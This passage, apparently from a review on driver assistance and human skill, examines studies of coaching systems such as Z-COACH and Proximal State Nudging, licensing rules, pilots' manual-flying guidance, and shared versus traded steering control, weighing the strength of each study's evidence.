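To decide what a learner should practice, Srivastava and colleagues looked for the skill at which help made the most difference. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which is the gap between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help. Practicing her worst skill would be a more obvious approach, but she may not be ready for it.

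Each person first drove two laps alone and two with assistance on every control, then one more alone. Z-COACH divides the track into stretches and estimates how relevant each skill is to each stretch. To work out these divisions, the researchers used expert laps and a racing coach's remarks to one student, such as "hold the brake hard." The system then calculates

score for a skill = Σ (relevance to stretch i) × (improvement with help on stretch i)

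Improvement means how much closer the learner came to the expert's path. The learner practices whichever of the three controls gets the highest score.

On a hypothetical track with only a hairpin and a straight, help brings the learner 10 points closer to the expert in the hairpin and 2 points closer on the straight.

| Skill (invented data) | Relevance to hairpin | Relevance to straight | Score |
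|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| Braking | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Throttle | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

This learner would practice steering, but that could be the wrong choice because the computer helped with all three controls at once. If her steering was already good and she was only braking too late, the help would improve her driving through the hairpin just as much, and the improvement would still be attributed mostly to steering.

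To check Z-COACH's choices, the researchers hired a professional racing coach to watch videos of 20 participants and rank what each should work on first. For participants who had received 80% assistance, Z-COACH's choices matched the coach's more than 90% of the time. Agreement was significantly lower when the calculation left out how people drove with assistance, and 5% assistance was less informative than 80%.

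That is encouraging, but the figure with 80% assistance comes from about ten people. The coach also thought most participants should learn to control the throttle before working on braking, and put braking first for only two of the 20. A system could therefore do fairly well just by rarely choosing the brake.

### Five minutes of coaching

After the laps used to choose a control, people practiced for five minutes, either with coaching or alone, and then drove three laps without assistance. The researchers used the first 20 of the 50 participants to compare strong and weak assistance, and randomly assigned only the last 30 to coaching or self-practice, so the comparison between the two kinds of practice is based on those 30.

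The table gives the average change from the first two laps to the last three, with the range of uncertainty in parentheses.

| Change after practice | Self-practice | Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | −11 s (−23.8 to 2.6) | −29 s (−38.7 to −19.5) |
| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | −3.4 (−21.2 to 14.4) | −33.5 (−49.1 to −17.9) |
| Jerkiness of the driving | 2.1 (−3.5 to 7.9) | −6.6 (−12.2 to −1.0) |
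| Share of laps finished within three minutes | +7 points (−20 to 33) | +28 points (6 to 49) |
| Distance from the expert's path | −1.1 (−2.5 to 0.3) | −5.4 (−13.5 to 2.7) |
| Consistency between laps | 2.6 (−2.2 to 7.4) | 2.4 (−0.2 to 5.0) |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. People coached on one control became faster, stayed on the track better and drove more smoothly. Their steering also became more like the expert's, with fewer of the large, swinging turns that beginners tend to make. They did not become more consistent than the self-practice group, and neither group's consistency clearly changed.

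The tests covered the whole task with no assistance, so the result is better evidence for automating some controls than any result from cruise control. The coached group had practiced driving the car unassisted less and still did better. In the pooled training research, people who practiced simultaneous parts of a task separately had done clearly worse than those who practiced the whole task.

Z-COACH divided the task but also gave drivers verbal guidance on which skill to practice, which may partly explain the difference. This guidance resembles training on the whole task with shifting emphasis, the method that did best in the pooled results. Advice to work on the throttle might have helped even if the computer had not automated any controls. Testing this would have required a group that got only the advice.

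The experiment also had no group that practiced a randomly chosen control, so it can't show whether Z-COACH's choice of control matters. The results combine everyone in the coached group, whichever control they practiced, so they don't show whether people who practiced steering got worse at braking, for example. Separate results for each control would have covered very few people, because the 30 participants were already split between two kinds of practice.

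The self-practice group had only five minutes on a track where a lap could take up to three minutes, which left very little time for drivers to discover what they were doing wrong. Coaching may have mainly sped up the first stage of learning, in which case the self-practice group might have caught up within an hour. The lap times are also harder to interpret because they exclude unfinished laps.

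Learners didn't necessarily notice the benefit. They found coaching on one control more challenging than assistance on all three, and about equally helpful. One person who had practiced steering said it was very difficult and didn't feel they were improving at the time, but was sure afterward that their steering had got better. A carmaker that judged such a system by how much customers liked it might drop the version that teaches them most.

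### Helping less where people can learn more

*Fake It till You Make It* (Bragg and Brunskill, 2019) had already proposed a way for computers to help people without stopping them from learning, called Stochastic Q-Bumpers. If the learner's action is much worse than the best one available, the system may override it, and is more likely to do so the worse the action is. It lets smaller mistakes through, so the learner sees what they lead to. Bragg and Brunskill reported good results on several tasks, including a complex flight control task. But the method requires a measure of how good every possible action is, and it assumes that learners update their behavior as a particular kind of computer program does.

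Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, wanted a method that would work with people. Their method steers the learner toward situations she can learn from, then reduces its help with everything instead of leaving her a particular control. It therefore tests dividing the task by situation.

The system first estimates the "learnability" of a situation s, such as entering a certain bend at a certain speed:

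learnability(s) = expected score from s with help − expected score from s without help

It converts the result to a number φ between 0 and 1. The idea is that a learner has little to gain where help makes no difference, because the situation is either too easy or too hard for her.

Next, the system compares several paths that the car could take. In the experiments, it gave equal weight to learning and to driving well:

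value of a path = 0.5 × average learnability + 0.5 × task score

Suppose a safe, familiar path has a learnability of 0.3 and a task score of 0.8, for a value of 0.55. A wider line into the bend has a learnability of 0.7 and a task score of 0.6, for a value of 0.65. The system would nudge the driver toward the wider line, even though taking it is slightly worse driving.

It also reduces its own share of the control:

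α′ = α × (1 − φ)

When α is 0.8, the computer has its full 80% share of control where learnability is zero. Its share falls to 20% where learnability is 0.75, so the learner controls most of what the car does.

The formula can overestimate learnability in situations that are much too hard for the learner. If the computer does 80% of the driving, it may get almost anyone through a bend that is far beyond their ability. Because help makes such a large difference, the bend gets a high score. Hard situations get a low score only if the learner would fail in them even with help.

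Before trying the method on people, the researchers tested it on simulated learners, programs that had to land a spacecraft in a simple video game. After 300 attempts, the programs trained with Proximal State Nudging landed better on their own than those trained with Bragg and Brunskill's method, with ordinary blending or with no help. However, these programs learned by trial and error over hundreds of crashes, so they are a poor model of a teenager learning to drive.

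### Racing and parking

The tests on people covered racing and parallel parking. Each task had 30 participants, split into three groups of ten. One group practiced with Proximal State Nudging, one with ordinary blending at 80% on every control, and one without assistance. Everyone drove without assistance before and after practicing.

In the racing study, people drove two laps alone, two practice laps and two more alone. The researchers had estimated learnability beforehand from other novices' laps, and it was highest around a tight turn near the end of the track. The system would encourage a slow driver to take that turn wide, and a faster one to concentrate on what came after it.

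In the parking study, each person made two attempts alone, four in practice and then four more alone. Two of the final four started from the same angle as before and two from an unfamiliar one. The researchers estimated how learnable a starting position was using 272 attempts by 17 other novices from eight positions. Before people began to park, the system guided them toward the position with the best estimate. This is close to segmentation because it sets up the start of the difficult stage.

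| Measure | Proximal State Nudging compared with ordinary blending | Compared with self-practice |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: gain in lap time | About five times as large | Significantly smaller |
| Racing: gains in smoothness and closeness to an expert's path | Larger, but not clearly so | Significantly larger |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Similar | Fewer than half as many |
| Parking: gains from the familiar angle | Larger, but mostly not significant | Larger, but mostly not significant |
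| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Fewer than 60% as many |

In racing, people learned the least from ordinary blending, which gave them 80% help with everything. They had few collisions in practice, but their driving without help improved little, probably because they could not tell which of their own inputs had worked. In the Michigan study, strong, constant help with steering also taught people less than help that faded.

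Drivers who practiced alone still improved their lap times the most. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these drivers focused on their times and neglected smooth control. That may be true, but the researchers had told participants to complete the lap as quickly as possible. Those who practiced alone also collided many times in practice, which would matter far more on a road than in a simulator.

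This result also fits poorly with the Z-COACH experiment, in which self-practice produced the smaller improvement in lap time on the same track. The methods differed, and the self-practice group in the earlier study had already driven two laps with strong assistance. Chance may also have contributed. With ten people in each group, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 1.3 standard deviations or larger.

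The strongest parking result came from the unfamiliar angle, where the gain was more than seven times as large as with ordinary blending. A ratio like this can exaggerate a difference because a small change in the lower number can alter it a lot. If one group improves by 7 seconds and another by 1, the ratio is 7, but one more second of improvement in the second group would cut it to 3.5. The effect was much less clear from the angle people had practiced, so the study doesn't show that the method makes ordinary parking practice much more effective.

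Even so, an advantage from a new angle is more interesting than one from the old angle because people had to adapt, whereas those in Wada's parking experiment could have memorized when to turn the wheel. People who practiced alone mostly described getting used to the sensitivity of the steering wheel, while those who had been nudged were more likely to describe learning where to turn. But the gap was 13 meters long, about twice the length of a typical street space, so the task was easier than ordinary street parking.

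The paper's subtitle refers to reducing "skill atrophy," but neither study measured atrophy. The participants were learning something new, so the studies could show at most that some people learned less than they could have. The results don't show whether the same methods would keep an experienced driver from losing skill.

### From the simulator to the road

Cruise control has one advantage over ordinary blending as a way to learn. It leaves the steering entirely to the driver, so if the car drifts toward the edge of the lane, she knows her own steering caused it. In this respect it is more like Z-COACH than the 80% blending that taught people little.

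Cruise control has little else in common with Z-COACH's training. Z-COACH's learners practiced one control for five minutes and then drove the whole lap themselves, while a driver using cruise control may not touch the pedals for an hour and may do the same the next day. Nobody has checked that she needs to practice steering. If she needs to practice using the throttle or brake instead, cruise control prevents her from doing so.

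She also has more uses for her spare attention than the people in the racing studies, who had come to learn and had little else to do.

The tests came too soon to show lasting learning, because the sessions were short and everyone took the final test the same day. An advantage after five minutes of coaching could disappear overnight, or self-practice could produce more durable learning, as it did in the lever experiment on the guidance hypothesis.

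The evidence supports at most a limited use of cruise control for beginners. It might help a beginner on her first few drives on a straight, busy road, if she is too overloaded to steer well and if she then practices the same road without it. On a winding road, she would do better to slow down and control both speed and steering herself, because choosing the speed is part of learning to steer there.

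A car that chose the right control for each learner would be harder to build for the road than for a race track. Z-COACH compared laps of the same empty track with and without help, and measured both against an expert's path. On a public road, traffic differs on every trip, and a driver who leaves the usual path may be giving a cyclist more room. Parking would be an easier place to begin because the car moves slowly and success is easy to judge. The parking study also used other people's attempts to estimate which starting positions were worth practicing, without measuring each new learner first.

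## Does the effect depend on how skilled the driver already is?

The effect probably depends on the driver's existing skill, although the reasoning for this is stronger than the evidence. A beginner has a lot of skill to gain and very little to lose, while the reverse is true of someone who has driven for thirty years. The same lane centering system could therefore keep a new driver from developing some skills but, at worst, slightly erode those of an experienced driver.

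In the gearbox study by Shinar and colleagues, only the novices noticed more road signs in an automatic than in a manual, which suggests that skill may matter. Automating a task frees little attention if the driver can already do it without thinking.

### How hard should practice be?

Guadagnoli and Lee (2004) proposed the challenge point framework to explain how the difficulty of a movement task affects learning. They distinguish a task's nominal difficulty, such as how short a parking space is, from its functional difficulty, which is how hard the task is for a particular person under particular conditions. People learn from the information their attempts give them, and an attempt gives little if its outcome was almost certain.

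The framework draws on information theory, which offers a simple way to illustrate this. If a driver parks successfully with probability p, learning whether an attempt succeeded gives her, on average,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. Suppose an experienced driver gets into a tight space 95% of the time and a beginner 5% of the time. Both get only about 0.29 bits per attempt. If guidance raises the beginner's success rate to 50%, she gets a full bit. The same guidance might raise the experienced driver's success rate to almost 100%, leaving her with almost nothing to learn.

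A driver who actually tries to park can see how far the car is from the curb, as well as whether she succeeded. But a learner can use only so much information at once, and a beginner reaches that limit sooner. The difficulty at which a beginner learns most, called the optimal challenge point, is therefore low at first and rises as she improves.

Assistance usually makes driving easier, so according to the framework it should help people for whom the task is too hard and hold back people for whom it is already about right. Wada's proposal to fit the difficulty to each driver and Z-COACH's choice of what to practice rest on similar reasoning. An experienced driver on an empty motorway learns little even without assistance, so she misses little learning by using it. The bigger concern for her is whether she still gets enough practice to keep her skill. *An extended challenge-based framework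 for practice design in sports coaching* distinguishes practice to maintain a skill from practice to learn one.

The framework is plausible but hard to test, because researchers rarely know a person's challenge point in advance. They can conclude that the task was too hard if help improves learning, or already easy enough if it doesn't. *The role of task difficulty in learning a visuomotor skill* describes the evidence for a single best level of difficulty as mixed.

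Making a task easier doesn't always help learners. In Wightman's carrier-landing experiment, the weaker students did worse with the lighter aircraft, even though they should have gained the most from it.

### Guidance for weaker and stronger learners

The best evidence on initial skill comes from the simulated wheelchair experiment by Marchal-Crespo and colleagues, in which a motorized steering wheel gave less help as people improved. It included 30 young adults and 32 people aged 65 to 92. The older participants' errors were about three times as large, and 13 of them could not finish their first run. With guidance, they steered as accurately as the young adults for the first seven runs, but the gap in accuracy returned as the guidance weakened.

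Older people as a group did not benefit significantly from guidance, but their results varied widely. Marchal-Crespo and colleagues therefore examined whether initial skill mattered more than age. People who had made larger errors before training improved more, with or without guidance. Some of this difference was inevitable because, as in Wada's parking experiment, the researchers measured improvement from those same initial errors.

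Comparing the guided and unguided groups is more informative, because this problem affects both. The link between large initial errors and large improvements was stronger in the guided group (p = 0.03 on a one-tailed test), which suggests that weaker learners benefited more from guidance. The researchers also split each age group by initial skill.

| Participants | Number of people | Did guidance improve steering a week later, compared with no guidance? |
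|---|---|---|
| Young, less skilled | 14 | Yes (p = 0.05) |
| Young, more skilled | 16 | No significant difference |
| Older, less skilled | 15 | Yes (p = 0.05, one-tailed) |
| Older, more skilled | 11 | No significant difference |

These results are fragile because each comparison involved only 11 to 16 people and the two positive results were barely significant. As with Wada's groups, they don't establish that the less skilled people benefited more than the others.

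The cutoff between "less skilled" and "more skilled" also differed by age, with an average error of about 9 cm for young people and 22.5 cm for older ones. A young person with an error of 12 cm therefore counted as less skilled, while an older person with an error of 20 cm counted as more skilled. If initial skill alone determined the benefit, the older person should have gained at least as much as the young one.

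A bigger problem for applying the results to drivers is that everyone had practiced with the wheelchair about equally. The less skilled participants had learned more slowly or were worse at the task, so the experiment doesn't compare people whose experience differs as much as a new driver's and a thirty-year driver's.

In both age groups, people who had trained with guidance straightened the wheelchair sooner after a bend. On straight stretches, guidance made no significant difference to how much people improved. This suggests that guidance can help a beginner learn when to straighten the wheel after a bend. An experienced driver already knows this in her own car, so she would learn little from lane centering on a straight motorway, and perhaps a beginner wouldn't learn much from it either.

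Age seemed to affect how much people remembered. In the week after training, the young adults kept essentially all of their improvement, while the older participants lost an average of 23% of theirs. Guidance made no detectable difference to this loss. An older person who has just learned to handle an unfamiliar vehicle may therefore need to practice again sooner than a younger one. These were newly learned skills, so the result doesn't mean older drivers quickly forget how to steer a car.

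Experiments with children also fit the idea that beginners benefit from guidance when a task is too hard to learn alone. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* reports that very young children had particular trouble controlling direction and speed at the same time. According to *Haptic guidance for enhancing human motor learning*, children aged 3 to 10 steered better after training with guidance, but not after training without it. The very young children's trouble with two controls at once is much like that of an overloaded learner driver, though a powered wheelchair is far simpler than a car in traffic.

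Beckers and Marchal-Crespo recommend using the challenge point framework to match this kind of training to a learner's initial skill. They also call for long-term studies that test whether the training improves performance on real tasks.

### Do experienced drivers use spare attention differently?

Mark Young and Neville Stanton tested drivers at four skill levels with four levels of automation in the Southampton driving simulator. Automation reduced mental workload fairly consistently across the skill levels. *What's skill got to do with it?* reports that skill had little effect on the workload drivers said they experienced. But on a second task that they did while driving, the effect of automation depended on skill. The patterns were most distinct among the least and most skilled drivers and with the least and most automation.

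The researchers also used eye movements to estimate how much attention drivers had available. With few exceptions, it fell along with workload at every skill level. This supports the theory of malleable attentional resources, which Miller relied on, and challenges the main argument for assistance as a teaching aid. In *The psychology of driving automation*, Stanton, Young and Walker argue that automation is unlikely to leave drivers with spare attention, because the amount they have depends on the demands of the task.

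If a driver's capacity for attention shrinks when driving gets easier, a beginner using adaptive cruise control may not have much extra attention for learning to steer. But de Winter and colleagues found that drivers responded faster to a side task when the car controlled more of the driving. Both could be true if capacity shrinks by less than the demands of driving do.

Young and Stanton's experiment examined attention while the assistance was on, so it can't show which drivers would gain or lose manual skill. Their study of braking, *Back to the future* (2007), has the same limitation. It tested skilled and unskilled drivers with two levels of automation, and reports much longer reaction times than in manual driving. The difference may not be due entirely to automation, because the manual data came from earlier tests.

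Experience seems to help drivers read traffic even when the car does much of the driving. In a thesis at the University of Toronto, Dengbo He (2020) compared novice and experienced drivers in a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, and in a car without automation. In both cars, the experienced drivers did more to anticipate what other traffic would do. Distraction made drivers worse at this.

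Assistance therefore doesn't replace the ability to anticipate. But the experienced drivers may have developed that ability during years of manual driving, so the result doesn't show whether someone could develop it just as well with assistance from the start.

### What learners need to practice

Learners may need different kinds of help for different maneuvers. In *Formalization of Pre-Learning Instructional Method Based on Information Processing of Learner Driver*, Kurihara, Shino and colleagues (2025) studied ten learners at a Japanese driving school who had mastered basics such as starting and turning. The learners studied written instructions for changing lanes and for steering through a narrow S-curve. Once they could reproduce the steps of a maneuver perfectly on paper, they tried it three times in a real car.

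Knowing the steps was not enough for learners to change lanes correctly. The analysis left out one learner who had already had lessons on lane changes. Of the other nine, only one carried out the whole procedure correctly by the third attempt. The other eight skipped the check to the right rear. Three of them had become worse since their first attempt, leaving out steps they had done before.

Kurihara and colleagues found that memorizing written steps worked poorly. They recommend having learners say the steps aloud and rehearse them in a parked car. They based this advice on what experienced instructors do and on earlier research, and did not test it against another method.

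One reason for the errors may be that nothing usually happens when a learner forgets to check behind her. A blind-spot warning could make this worse, because if it stays off whenever the lane is clear, a learner who never looks will usually come to no harm. An experienced driver may already have a habit of looking when she starts to rely on the warning.

In the S-curve, mistakes were obvious because a wheel went over the edge of the road. Only three of the ten learners completed both their second and third attempts without such a mistake. All three had stopped repeatedly during their first attempt, which gave them time to look at the edges and predict where the car would go. On later attempts, they drove through without stopping.

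Stopping may have helped, but the evidence is weak. Three learners who did not stop on their first attempt all failed, as did four who repeatedly slowed down. Of the seven who slowed or stopped, three succeeded. If slowing or stopping made no difference, all three successes would still have fallen in that group about 29% of the time. The learners also chose whether to stop, and the researchers noticed that one who slowed down but failed had steered more abruptly than a successful learner.

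Even so, the experiment suggests a problem with automating speed for a beginner. These learners could make the task easier by stopping whenever they needed to think, and harder again when they were ready. A system that chose the speed would have to detect when the learner needed time to think.

### Learning with assistance from the start

A person who learns to drive in a car with assistance may never acquire some of the skills that older drivers are at risk of losing. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about later generations of plant operators.

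How much practice a beginner loses depends on the system. Automated parking could leave her with no parking practice, while lane centering mainly takes away practice on roads where steering is easy.

The Utah and IIHS studies of everyday use can't show how large the loss is, because their participants already knew how to drive.

Crash records could be misleading even if they identified which new drivers had assistance. Suppose, with invented figures, that new drivers without it have 10 crashes per million kilometers. Those with it have 6 per million kilometers while it is on and 12 while it is off, and they use it for half of their driving. Their overall rate is

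0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 crashes per million kilometers

Drivers with assistance systems appear safer overall, although they crash more often when driving by hand. That higher crash rate wouldn't prove that they are less skilled, because they might switch the system off mainly on difficult roads. Drivers whose families can afford newer cars may also differ in other ways.

A driving school could make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning learners to practice with lane centering on or off for the same number of hours, then testing everyone without it at the end of the course and again several months later. With about 64 learners in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

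### What licensing rules require

Technology has made changing gear unnecessary for many drivers, and licensing authorities already have a way to deal with this. Under *Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), someone who takes the practical test in an automatic gets a license limited to automatics. To avoid or remove that limit on an ordinary car license, the driver must pass a separate test in a manual car or complete at least seven hours of training in one. EU member states must apply the new rules from 26 November 2029.

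The directive's test requirements place no similar restriction on drivers who pass with driver assistance on. Examiners must assess whether candidates properly use assistance systems and other equipment, such as mirrors and seat belts. The requirements don't specify which systems candidates may use or require them to drive part of the test without assistance. Van den Beukel and colleagues reported in 2021 that candidates in the Netherlands could use any system except automated parking.

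The practical test still covers plenty of manual driving. It includes at least 25 minutes on the road, with junctions, bends and turns, where lane centering is often little help. But it could miss weaknesses in the skills that assistance seems most likely to affect. Examiners need to test only two maneuvers from a list that includes reversing, turning around, parking and braking accurately, so a candidate may never have to park. They test reactions to a hazard only if one arises, unless the country uses a simulator.

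The new rules are more specific about what drivers must know. The theory test has to cover the benefits, limitations and risks of assistance, how it can affect a driver's awareness and behavior, and what the driver remains responsible for. Learning this could help a new driver understand that she must keep watching the road. But it wouldn't teach her to steer or park when the system is off, just as memorizing the steps didn't teach the Japanese learners to change lanes.

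The European Union allows, but does not require, member states to help licensed drivers recover knowledge and skills they no longer show.

Copying the automatic-only license would not work well for assistance. Whether a car has a clutch pedal is fixed, and a driver who can't use one finds out almost immediately. Lane centering, however, can switch off mid-journey, and the driver then has to steer even if her license covers only assisted driving. It would be more practical to test part of every candidate's driving, including parking, with the assistance off. The directive sets only minimum requirements for the test, so a country could add this itself.

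## How can manual skill be kept when assistance is used every day?

The surest way to keep a manual skill is probably to practice it, although nobody has established how much unassisted driving is enough. Carmakers could also design assistance that leaves more of the steering to the driver, which should preserve some practice. Recent research on training has mostly studied a different skill, supervising the system, and has rarely measured how well people drive without assistance. A few manual skills may not be worth keeping.

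### Practicing by hand

Airlines have faced this problem longer than drivers have. *Flightpath Management* (2022), published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. This should sometimes include the whole departure and arrival, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides when it is sensible, based on factors such as the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. Pilots should also practice with different combinations of systems, such as the autothrottle without the autopilot. This advice is not binding, but US airlines must train pilots in certain hand-flown maneuvers, such as recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

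The FAA counts both handling the controls and the mental work of flying without a moving map or a flight director as manual flying. That mental work is close to what the 747 pilots found hardest. For a driver, the equivalent might be keeping a gap in dense traffic without adaptive cruise control, or reversing into a space without a camera. The FAA also cautions that pilots know many of the standard exercises in advance, so doing them well may be poor evidence of skill elsewhere. Likewise, a driver who parks by hand only in her own garage may not be able to tell how well she would park anywhere else.

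It is unclear how much practice pilots need. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory for aviation in the Americas, reports a survey of 5,650 people, who generally thought that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice, but the survey did not measure those skills. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding that short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who probably make fewer landings, although the two groups flew different aircraft.

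De Winter and colleagues also describe a 1958 laboratory experiment which suggests that short refreshers could restore lost skill. People learned to keep a model plane level and pointed straight ahead despite disturbances. After one or two years without practice they did worse than before, but they recovered in about 15 minutes. A driver whose steering had declined that much would be safer relearning on a quiet road than on a wet bend where lane centering has just switched off.

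Flying by hand for practice is usually less precise and gives the crew more to do. EASA, the European regulator, also encourages hand flying in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but it wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do it on commercial flights. It recommends that airlines monitor flight data to see whether deviations become larger or more frequent. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except during takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

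Private pilots are a closer match for ordinary drivers, since flying is not their job. According to AVweb's *FAA Wants GA Hand Flying Skills Checked*, the US regulator has told instructors to emphasize hand flying in private pilots' periodic reviews, but most drivers never have such a review.

Official guidance for drivers concentrates on using the systems properly. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* lists several examples. China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 requiring carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. The association of North American licensing agencies recommends teaching drivers what the systems can do, how to turn them on and off, and the risk of relying on them too much. The UK's transport department has suggested in-car lessons and demonstrations at the point of sale. None of these measures,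 as the paper describes them, asks people to keep driving regularly without assistance.

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed how owner's manuals from 12 carmakers name and describe each system and what safety guidance they give, so the review doesn't establish whether any carmaker recommends practising driving without assistance.

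Drivers can practice without a rule requiring it. The Utah commuters mostly complied when researchers asked them to drive manually one day a week. An experienced driver would probably maintain more skill by parking in a few unfamiliar spaces, or driving through busy traffic without cruise control, than by steering along a motorway for an hour, which exercises the skill least likely to fade. She can leave automatic emergency braking on, since it acts only at the last moment and takes away almost no practice. Turning off the other systems removes whatever protection they offer, so she shouldn't practice when she is exhausted. A new driver needs far more manual driving than this, because she is still learning.

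### Sharing the steering or taking turns

A car could also keep the driver in practice through shared control, which leaves the driver part of the steering. The alternative is traded control, in which the driver watches while the system steers and takes over when the system can't. A car can combine the two, for example by trading control of speed through adaptive cruise control while sharing the steering through torque on the wheel.

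In a debate-style article by De Winter and colleagues, Abbink argues that drivers should share the steering with the system rather than hand it over. He thinks that drivers who feel the system's torque through the wheel stay involved and notice its limits, and he expects them to lose less skill. He points to a 2008 simulator experiment in which the system failed without warning just before a bend. Every driver who had handed over the steering left the road, while those who had shared it stayed in their lane. This is good evidence about drivers' readiness to take over, but it doesn't show a difference in skill, because those who left the road may have been able to steer around a bend they were prepared for.

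De Winter replies that sharing control improves lane keeping only modestly and leaves room for human error. He takes crash rates from a simulator experiment on swerving around a pedestrian, then assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. For 1,000 emergencies, he calculates 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares control with the driver and applies strong torque, and 228 if the torque is weak.

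Those numbers are a good reason to automate emergency maneuvers, which drivers rarely practice anyway, but they have little to do with everyday skill. Abbink accepts automatic emergency braking and steering for cases beyond human ability, and in principle a car could combine them with shared steering the rest of the time.

Neither side has direct evidence about skill. De Winter calls the claim that sharing control causes less deskilling than trading control "entirely speculative." He thinks the long-term effects of sharing could even be worse, because the wheel feels different each time the driver switches between assisted and manual driving. He also cites the guidance hypothesis, but it is about learning new movements, so it is a weak reason to expect an experienced driver to lose a skill she already has.

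Abbink's argument works best if the system's steering torque is too weak to steer well without the driver. De Winter counts Volvo's Pilot Assist as shared control, yet drivers in the IIHS trial became much more likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with it. If the system can hold the lane by itself, a driver can switch from sharing control to trading it by letting go of the wheel.

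Shared control can also annoy drivers. In a test-track comparison that Petermeijer describes, the system steered close to a parked car as it passed. Drivers with traded control switched the system off when they took over, while those with shared control could correct its steering without switching it off. They had to push against its torque to do so, but still preferred sharing.

As a compromise, Petermeijer proposes choosing between trading and sharing control according to how complex the surroundings are. Trading control suits simple roads such as motorways, where the driver seldom has to step in and the system can give plenty of warning. Sharing control suits more complex roads, where the driver may have to correct the system at any moment. In the most complex traffic, the driver should steer alone. He offers this as a hypothesis about safety and performance, but it would also help preserve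 skill, because drivers would still get the most useful steering practice while giving up the easiest.

### Guidance that tempts people to speed

In an earlier experiment, *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) found a drawback of shared steering. Twenty-four people drove a curved 13.9 km route in a simulator, once without guidance and once with each of three kinds of guidance. Cones marked a lane 2.2 meters wide, which left a 1.8-meter-wide car just 20 cm on each side. People chose their own speed and tried not to hit the cones.

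Continuous guidance predicted where the car would be 0.7 seconds later and applied torque in proportion to the error. A speed-limited version did the same up to 125 km/h, then weakened until it disappeared at 130 km/h. Between those speeds, it multiplied the torque by

(130 − v) / 5

where v is the speed in km/h, so at 127 km/h the driver got 60% of the normal torque. Edge guidance stayed off until the predicted position was at least 20 cm from the center, which meant that the car was about to leave the lane.

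| Average | No guidance | Continuous | Speed-limited | Edge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 105.7 km/h | 113.3 km/h | 106.4 km/h | 108.3 km/h |
| Share of time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Steering reversals per minute | 44 | 31 | 29 | 38 |
| Torque from the system | None | 0.21 Nm | 0.19 Nm | 0.06 Nm |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

People used some of the help from continuous guidance to drive about 7% faster, which raises the sideways force on a given bend by about 15%. They still spent less time outside the lane. The speed-limited version prevented the increase in speed, but only because its threshold was close to the speeds people wanted to drive. On an 80 km/h road, a threshold of 125 km/h would not discourage speeding.

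Edge guidance looks the most promising for keeping skill. Drivers changed steering direction almost as often as they did without help, which suggests that they were still doing most of the steering themselves. The guidance also cut time outside the lane nearly in half. Its effect on speeding is less certain, since average speed did not differ significantly from that under either manual driving or continuous guidance.

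Melman and colleagues did not test whether people's unguided steering had changed afterward, and a drive of about eight minutes would have been too short to show a loss of skill. Steering reversals are also only a rough measure of practice, because a driver who makes fewer mistakes has fewer to correct.

Designers could go further by using fading or Proximal State Nudging, although researchers have tested these methods only for teaching new skills. On public roads, the car would also sometimes have to let a driver make a mistake that it could have prevented.

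### Training people to supervise

Supervising a driver-assistance system means knowing when it may fail, watching the road and deciding when to take over. A driver could do all of this well and still steer badly.

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments in which 120 people received training and were tested in a simulator. Penn State ran the experiments for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. All 60 people in the first experiment watched a video about adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and partial automation. One group also received corrections to their quiz answers, and another learned about distraction and trusting the systems too much. Quiz scores rose in every group, but most in the group that received corrections, whose score on the cruise control questions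 went from 62% to 91%.

The extra lessons did not help people decide when to switch the systems off. All three groups made the right choice about 70% of the time. Almost everyone (98%) switched off cruise control in heavy traffic, but only 43% did so for a dark tunnel. But the simulated systems never failed, so a driver who left cruise control on in the tunnel saw nothing go wrong. The experiment also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the basic video improved decisions. In the second experiment, lessons in a real car raised quiz scores more than videos did, but again no kind of training led to clearly better decisions.

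The first experiment did include some manual steering. Zhang, Kim and Brennan measured SDLP after people had switched off lane keeping, and while they steered with cruise control on. The average was 36 cm in the group that had learned about distraction and trust, 42 cm in the group with only the basic video and 45 cm in the group with corrections. A video is very unlikely to have taught people to steer, but the first group may have paid more attention or driven more slowly. Its members may also have been steadier drivers to begin with, since nobody tested their steering before the training.

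Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared three kinds of lesson for 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Some read extracts from owner's manuals, some read a short illustrated guide on a tablet, and some practiced eight scenarios in a simulator. Quiz scores rose in all three groups. Right after the lesson, the manual readers' scores on the multiple-choice questions were up about 49 percentage points, and the short-guide readers gained about 18 points more.

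Within a week, everyone drove a real car, mostly on highways, for about 37 minutes. The people who had read the short guide switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manuals, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. The researchers interpret this as safer use, but switching the systems on more often doesn't show that anyone drove more safely. The researchers did not measure manual skill. If the guide made people use the systems more, it may have slightly reduced their manual practice.

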